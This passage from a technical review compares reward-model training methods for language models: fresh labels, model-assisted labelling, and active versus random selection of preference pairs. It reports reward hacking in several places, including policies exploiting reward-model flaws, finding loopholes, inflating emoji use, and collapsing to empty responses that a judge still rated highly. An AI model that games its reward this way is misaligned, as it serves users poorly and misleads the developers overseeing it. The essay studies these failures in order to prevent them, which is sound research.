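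Fresh labels did not prevent overoptimization. The reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually large lead. A reward model trained on conversations with internal testers rated it higher only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The model also began using far more emoji, which the researchers reduced by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data.

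After this, they aimed for a reward-model win rate of about 60% per version and treated 65% as the limit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to leads of about 0.4 and 0.6 points, compared with 0.9 for version 12. Limiting the win rate is a practical way to stop each round before its peak, and the next three versions improved engagement again. But smaller steps require more rounds, and so more batches of labels. "True reward" here means engagement, which isn't the same as being good for the user.

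Prompts, like labels, can go out of date. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user.

### Letting models label the rest

If every round needs a new batch, the cost depends on how much of the labelling people have to do. The votes in *WorldPM* cost its developers nothing, and they made later labels more useful. On a test of polished but wrong or irrelevant answers, a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 7,000 expert comparisons scored 83.1% without the votes and 89.8% with them as a first stage of training. Training on 800,000 other comparisons without the votes gave 87.9%.

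On this test, free votes and 7,000 labels beat a dataset more than 100 times as large. But on a coding test, the small dataset with votes reached 69.3%, compared with 72.2% for the large dataset without them. The votes came from forum users judging one another's answers, so they can't replace labels on a policy's newest exploits.

Liu and colleagues used language models to extend human judgement to more data. People first verified the labels on a small set of comparisons. The researchers then tested a reward model on this set and, for each mistake, looked up as many as eight similar pairs that nobody had checked. Language models, given human-verified examples, labelled those pairs. Eight repetitions produced about a million pairs. Language models and two reward models, one trained only on human-verified labels, then filtered tens of millions of public comparisons without further human involvement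 and kept 26 million.

Each pair from the stage that involved people therefore supported at least 26 pairs in the final dataset. The best reward model trained on that dataset had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%. In a preliminary version of the experiment, training on about 290,000 of the curated pairs was enough to beat the earlier model, so quantity alone can't explain most of the advantage.

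In a test of the first repetition, human filtering of the data raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models without human examples raised it by 0.1. People who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had written criteria for each comparison and tools such as search engines and AI assistants improved it by 3.2. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from helping labellers check their answers than from hiring more of them.

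Liu and colleagues also measured how often different methods agreed with the labels that people had verified.

| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

This comparison favours methods that use language models, because the people who verified the labels also used language models. The labelling models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's models would probably do better.

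If the models' mistakes were random, their lower agreement would hardly matter. The number of labels needed to settle a close question is proportional to 1/(2q − 1)², where q is the chance that each label is right. With q at 63% for models and 76% for people, four model labels would be as informative as one human label, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But when Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered comparisons, many of them labelled by models, the reward model got no better than it was at the start. The most likely explanation is that the mistakes were systematic. The researchers noticed strong biases that differed from one language model to another, so they combined the answers of several.

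Filtering can preserve a bias that the labeller and the reward model share. One of Liu and colleagues' filters kept a comparison without further checks whenever its existing label matched the current reward model's prediction. If both wrongly favoured a padded answer, the comparison stayed in the training data and reinforced the error. The reward model trained only on human-verified labels could catch some of these errors, but only the kinds that people had corrected.

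We can also learn little about strong optimization from this evidence. Liu and colleagues' reward models kept improving best-of-n results in nearly all of their tests, but the benchmark provided only 32 responses per prompt, which limits the KL divergence to 2.5 nats. All the comparisons came from existing public datasets, not from a policy trained against the reward model they were meant to correct.

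Labelling a current policy's exploits is harder, because those are the responses a model is most likely to mislabel. In the experiment with simulated regulations, the policy's own model missed most of the loopholes the policy had found. A labelling model that missed the same exploits would mark them as good responses, and each fresh round of labels would reinforce the reward model's error.

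## Does choosing which comparisons to label beat labelling at random in practice?

A developer who collects fresh labels during training also has to decide which of the policy's responses people will compare. The simplest rule is to pick two at random. In theory, choosing more carefully could save nearly all of the labels or almost none, depending on what the reward model has to learn. Of two spring 2026 studies on real language models, one reported a more than tenfold saving, and the other found that random choice did about as well as a much slower adaptive method.

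### Asking where 100 predictions disagree

The large saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. Their simulated labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. In each comparison, it scored both responses and sampled its choice from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy.

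For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. To choose which pair to label, the researchers attached 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model's main network. Each head computes its own score for a response from the same internal features, so each pair gets 100 predictions of how likely the labeller is to prefer one response over the other. The method selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

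The variance across heads helps separate the model's ignorance from noise in the labels. If every head gives the first response a 50% chance of being preferred, the variance is zero and a label would be mostly noise. If half the heads predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but either label would be evidence against half of the heads.

One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in food was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

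Heads trained on the same labels could easily end up agreeing everywhere, including where they are all wrong. To prevent this, each head adds the outputs of two networks, one random and fixed, the other trained. The trained network learns to compensate for the random one on labelled responses but not on very different ones, so the heads keep disagreeing on those.

The method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could return to a version from before the collapse or delay it with a lower learning rate, but both fixes limited how good the policy became. Asghari and colleagues avoided the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every training signal.

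Suppose the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another. Without the nudge, the training signal is the predicted chance of winning minus one half, which is +0.2 for the better response and −0.2 for the worse one. An illustrative nudge of 0.05 changes these to +0.25 and −0.15. This probably helps because lowering a response's probability moves that probability to other text, which may be worse. The nudge makes training rely more on raising the probability of responses the policy already writes.

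With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy beat the starting model as often as a policy trained offline on 200,000. The offline policy also benefited from early stopping, because the researchers saved it at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on a separate set of prompts.

### Fresh labels or chosen labels?

The tenfold figure comes from comparing two methods that differ in several ways. Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate methods, which help separate the effect of choosing which comparisons to label from the effect of using fresh comparisons.

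| Method | Responses come from | Reward model and policy change | Pair labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | After all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous period | Every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current policy | Every 64 labels | Random, from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The current policy | Every 64 labels | Highest variance, from 16 responses |

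The difference between the online and information-directed methods best isolates the effect of choosing which comparisons to label, because both methods label the current policy's responses and use the nudge. The information-directed method's reward model also has a more complex main scoring head, but the researchers found that a more complex head did not help the other methods. The difference between the offline and online methods combines the effects of fresh labels, the nudge and a different way of picking responses for policy training.

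All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and the information-directed method did best. Asghari and colleagues credit both online learning and the choice of comparisons with enormous gains, but they report a label saving only for the full method, which needed about a tenth as many labels, and not for online training with random pairs. They say earlier work on active exploration reported savings of two to five times. If choosing comparisons saved that much here, the other changes would account for the remaining factor of two to five. This split is a rough guess, but choosing comparisons probably doesn't account for the whole saving.

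### A power law, not an exponential

The saving also grew with the number of labels. To project it further, Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate w after n labels with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ between methods. From these curves, they expect a million labels with their method to match a billion offline labels.

If both curves have this form, the number of offline labels needed to match n adaptive ones is proportional to some power of n. The two reported matches determine that power. From the first match to the second, the number of adaptive labels grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, while the number of offline labels grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. The power is therefore log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2.

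| Adaptive labels | Offline labels for the same win rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9,800 | 2 times |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 times |
| 100,000 | 6.6 million | 66 times |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 times |

The exact power is uncertain because the reported match is approximate. For example, the power would be 2.0 if 15,000 adaptive labels matched 200,000 offline ones.

This is a polynomial saving, far smaller than the exponential saving of binary search. In a binary search for a cutoff, doubling the number of chosen labels squares the number of random labels they can replace. If that applied here, 40,000 adaptive labels would match 40 billion offline ones, but the power law gives about 900,000. Still, the saving keeps growing, which is better than the fixed factor that theory gives when noise dominates.

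The billion-label figure comes from extending the offline curve about 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 prompts available for training. Over that range, a small error in the predicted win rate would make the label count badly wrong. For example, if the offline policy's loss rate shrank in proportion to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of labels, reducing it by a tenth would take 2.9 times as many labels.

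The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. Offline training might level off at a lower rate if every label is for the starting policy's responses, and then no number of offline labels would match the adaptive method. If the adaptive method levels off at the lower rate instead, the saving could be much smaller than a thousandfold.

### Savings in other experiments

Several smaller studies, using quite different selection rules, found that choosing comparisons helps. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applied a method from the statistics of experimental design to the last layer of a reward model. A comparison provides more information about that layer's weights when the two responses have very different features and when the outcome is hard to predict. If p is the predicted chance that one response wins, the information is proportional to p(1 − p). This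 is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.018 for a four-point gap in predicted reward, so a label on the lopsided pair provides about 7% as much information.

Shen and colleagues' rule, called D-optimal design, picks the set of comparisons that most reduces the volume of the region of plausible weights. They compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimal design and a version that also counted earlier labels gave the most accurate rankings and the most stable training. Both worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. The researchers did not calculate how many labels the improvement saves.

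*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) extended a similar idea from the last layer to the whole language model, using policies trained with DPO. For each comparison, the researchers calculated how the model's weights would have to change to widen the gap between the two responses. They then requested labels for the comparisons whose required changes differed most from those of comparisons already labelled.

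In each round, Lin and colleagues chose 50 comparisons from 3,000. Across three language models and two tasks, the resulting policies generally earned higher average rewards than policies trained on random comparisons. In a further experiment, they trained two versions of the same language model on different text, then trained each version separately on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that was best for one version was the worst for the other, so comparisons chosen for the current model may be a poor choice for its successor.

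A simpler rule is to have people compare the two responses whose predicted scores are closest. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* by training Llama 3 8B with DPO. Pairs with the smallest predicted gaps gave the best results, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest gaps. The model's predictions were right for only 55% of the smallest-gap pairs, compared with 63% of the largest-gap pairs, so the model could learn more from labels on the close pairs.

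The most detailed comparison of selection rules favours large gaps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and used another language model as the labeller. They tested each set of labels twice, by training a policy with DPO and by training a new reward model. The table shows the gains in score over the starting model, in percentage points.

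| Pair chosen for each prompt | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that both seem good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that seems good and one that seems bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that still seems plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same large model over the same small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

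The two rules that selected pairs with large gaps clearly beat random choice. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 labels on these pairs led to better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs. Reward models benefited much less, needing about 40,000 labels on selected pairs to match the 60,000 on random ones.

The last row helps explain the difference. It uses no labels, because the researchers assumed that a model with 32 billion parameters had answered better than one with 0.6 billion. It produced the best policy but the worst reward model. Much of the benefit for DPO must therefore come from showing the policy good answers beside bad ones, not from learning anything new about preferences. For a developer trying to keep a reward model accurate, the saving of a third is more relevant.

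### When random choice does just as well

In an early test on language models, Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found that none of its methods for choosing comparisons significantly outperformed random choice. The test used the human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project. At each step, the method being tested picked the comparison it ranked most useful from 16 random ones, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The methods favoured comparisons where the model was least sure of the answer, where several models disagreed, or where a randomly chosen model predicted the highest reward.

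Labelling the comparisons the model is least sure about can fail because people often disagree about summaries, so many of those comparisons are close calls. Choosing comparisons on which several models disagree should avoid this problem, but in a test with a simulated labeller, disagreement correlated only weakly with the models' actual errors (at most 0.36, even with 42 models). Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

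*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. The researchers trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using 10,000 examples in each setting. Their adaptive method first kept the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. The simulated labellers ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

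The paper reports average win rates for 27 combinations of task, labeller and policy. Random choice had the higher win rate in 17 and the adaptive method in 10. Many of the differences were small, but some were not. For example, with GPT-5-mini as the labeller, one policy trained to be harmless reached a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with pairs chosen by the adaptive method.

The adaptive method gave no consistent gain and also took 20 times as long per training cycle, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time would matter little if the method saved labels, since three minutes on one GPU is less than the five minutes that Gleave and Irving allow for a single human comparison.

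Oh and colleagues found that choosing comparisons adaptively had the clearest benefit in settings where training tended to collapse. When they trained Gemma 2B to be harmless, using randomly chosen comparisons lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one labeller and 12.4 with another, while the adaptive method hardly changed it.

Much of this protection may be due to luck. Each setting had only three runs, and the average drop of 9.6 points had a standard deviation of 15.9. Those figures are consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing. On a dataset of general instructions, the adaptive method had average drops of more than 9 points in three of nine settings, the same number as random choice.

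### Why the results differ

The two 2026 studies conflict less than their main results suggest, because they used different baselines. The DeepMind study measured its tenfold saving against offline labels. Oh and colleagues compared chosen fresh labels with random fresh labels, which is a much harder test. The matching comparison in the DeepMind study is between its online and information-directed methods, but the size of that saving is unknown. Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since one study used models of up to 7 billion parameters and the other used a model of 9 billion.

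The studies also chose different comparisons. Oh and colleagues selected those with the largest predicted gaps, which are the ones the model is most confident about. Yang and colleagues had already found that this rule does worse than random choice, and Lin and colleagues found the same for a closely related method on Llama 2. They suggest that large predicted gaps are useful early on, when many of them are confident mistakes, but that later the model is right about most of them and the labels only confirm what it has learned. Oh and colleagues tested no other adaptive rule, so their result is weak evidence about methods that look for disagreement.

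Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality probably worked in *ActiveUltraFeedback* because the responses came from 30 different models. A predicted gap between a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer is usually real, and DPO can learn from the strong answer even when the label is predictable. Responses from a single policy rarely differ that much. The rule that produced the best reward model chose pairs with the largest plausible gap, so it also favoured responses whose predicted quality was uncertain.

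Better estimates of uncertainty may explain why choosing comparisons by disagreement worked for Asghari and colleagues but not for Gleave and Irving. Asghari and colleagues' fixed random networks directly address the problem of models that are too alike. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Melikidze and colleagues also used an ensemble of small heads, and labelling the most uncertain pairs improved their reward model by only 1.9 points over random choice. They treat differences below 2 points as noise. Their pairs came from other models, and they trained the final reward model separately from the one that chose the comparisons. In Asghari and colleagues' study, the reward model chose its own comparisons from the responses of the policy it was training.

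The saving also depends on the number of labels. The power law above implies only about a 1.5-fold saving at 4,096 labels, the number Gleave and Irving used. In the same summarization project, doubling the number of labels added 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, so a 1.5-fold saving would add about 0.7 points. Gleave and Irving's accuracy figure for a model of that size, trained on all 92,858 comparisons, had a margin of error of 3 points, so their experiment could easily have missed a saving as large as the DeepMind results imply.

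Random choice is also a strong baseline because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. As a result, two random responses from the current policy may well include an exploit. The table shows how much a perfect choice among 16 responses could add.

| Share of responses that are exploits | A random pair includes one | The 16 responses include one | Greatest possible improvement |
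|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 7.9 times |
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 7.5 times |
| 10% | 19% | 81% | 4.3 times |
| 50% | 75% | Over 99.9% | 1.3 times |

Choosing which comparisons to label helps most while an exploit is still rare. Even then, people see the exploit at most eight times as often as they would with random pairs, because a random pair already covers two of the 16 responses. Once the policy uses an exploit in half its responses, people find it almost as quickly by labelling random pairs.

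Using real people could reduce these savings further. All the positive results in these studies came from simulated labellers, which can judge a close pair as easily as an obvious one. Yang and colleagues point out that some pairs are harder for people to annotate, and that their label counts don't account for this. If people were right 76% of the time on random pairs but only 60% on chosen ones, settling a chosen pair would take about seven times as many labels as settling a random one. Zhao and Jun provide some positive evidence from human comparisons. Their algorithm beat random choice on Anthropic's public dataset, though they trained only a linear layer.

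### Does choosing comparisons delay overoptimization?

A higher win rate does not show how far the policy can move before the true reward starts to fall. None of these studies tested this by training two reward models on the same number of labels, one with chosen comparisons and one with random ones, and then optimizing a policy hard against each. The better reward model would be the one whose policy reached a higher true reward and moved further before that reward began to fall.

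Shen and colleagues came closest. They generated 500 responses to each test prompt, took the one each reward model scored highest, and scored it with the simulated labeller. Best-of-500 has a KL divergence of up to 5.2 nats, far more than the 1.2 nats of Zhao and Jun's best-of-8 test. D-optimal design still did better than the other rules. But they tested only one value of n, so their results can't show where the true reward peaks, or whether choosing which comparisons to label moves the peak.

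Experiments by Yang and colleagues also provide tentative evidence that better-chosen labels delay overoptimization. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, a policy trained on random pairs improved and then got worse, while one trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps kept improving. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge to check that the policies weren't just exploiting the simulated labeller. However, they compared the policies by round rather than at equal distances from the starting policy, so the policy trained on random pairs may simply have moved further.

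Asghari and colleagues prevented a collapse in the simulated labeller's win rate, and therefore in true reward. But they did so with the nudge, which they also used with random pairs, so this result is not evidence that choosing comparisons helps. Their KL penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent weights instead of its starting point, so it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from that starting point.

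The win rate a labeller gives a policy can also rise while the policy becomes useless. In one of the runs by Oh and colleagues, responses averaged 206 characters at the start, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The safety-focused reward model used as the judge still put the policy's win rate above 70%. Choosing comparisons more cleverly would not have helped, because the exploitable flaw was in the simulated labeller that would have judged them.

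Methods based on disagreement can miss errors that all the models share, as Bukharin and colleagues' attacker can. If all 100 heads give the 400-word answer in the length example the same undeserved lead, the variance is zero, so the method selects a different pair for labelling and the exploit remains. The fixed random networks reduce this risk only if a 400-word answer is unfamiliar to the heads. A developer could guard against shared errors by reserving some labels for random pairs or for the policy's highest-scoring responses.
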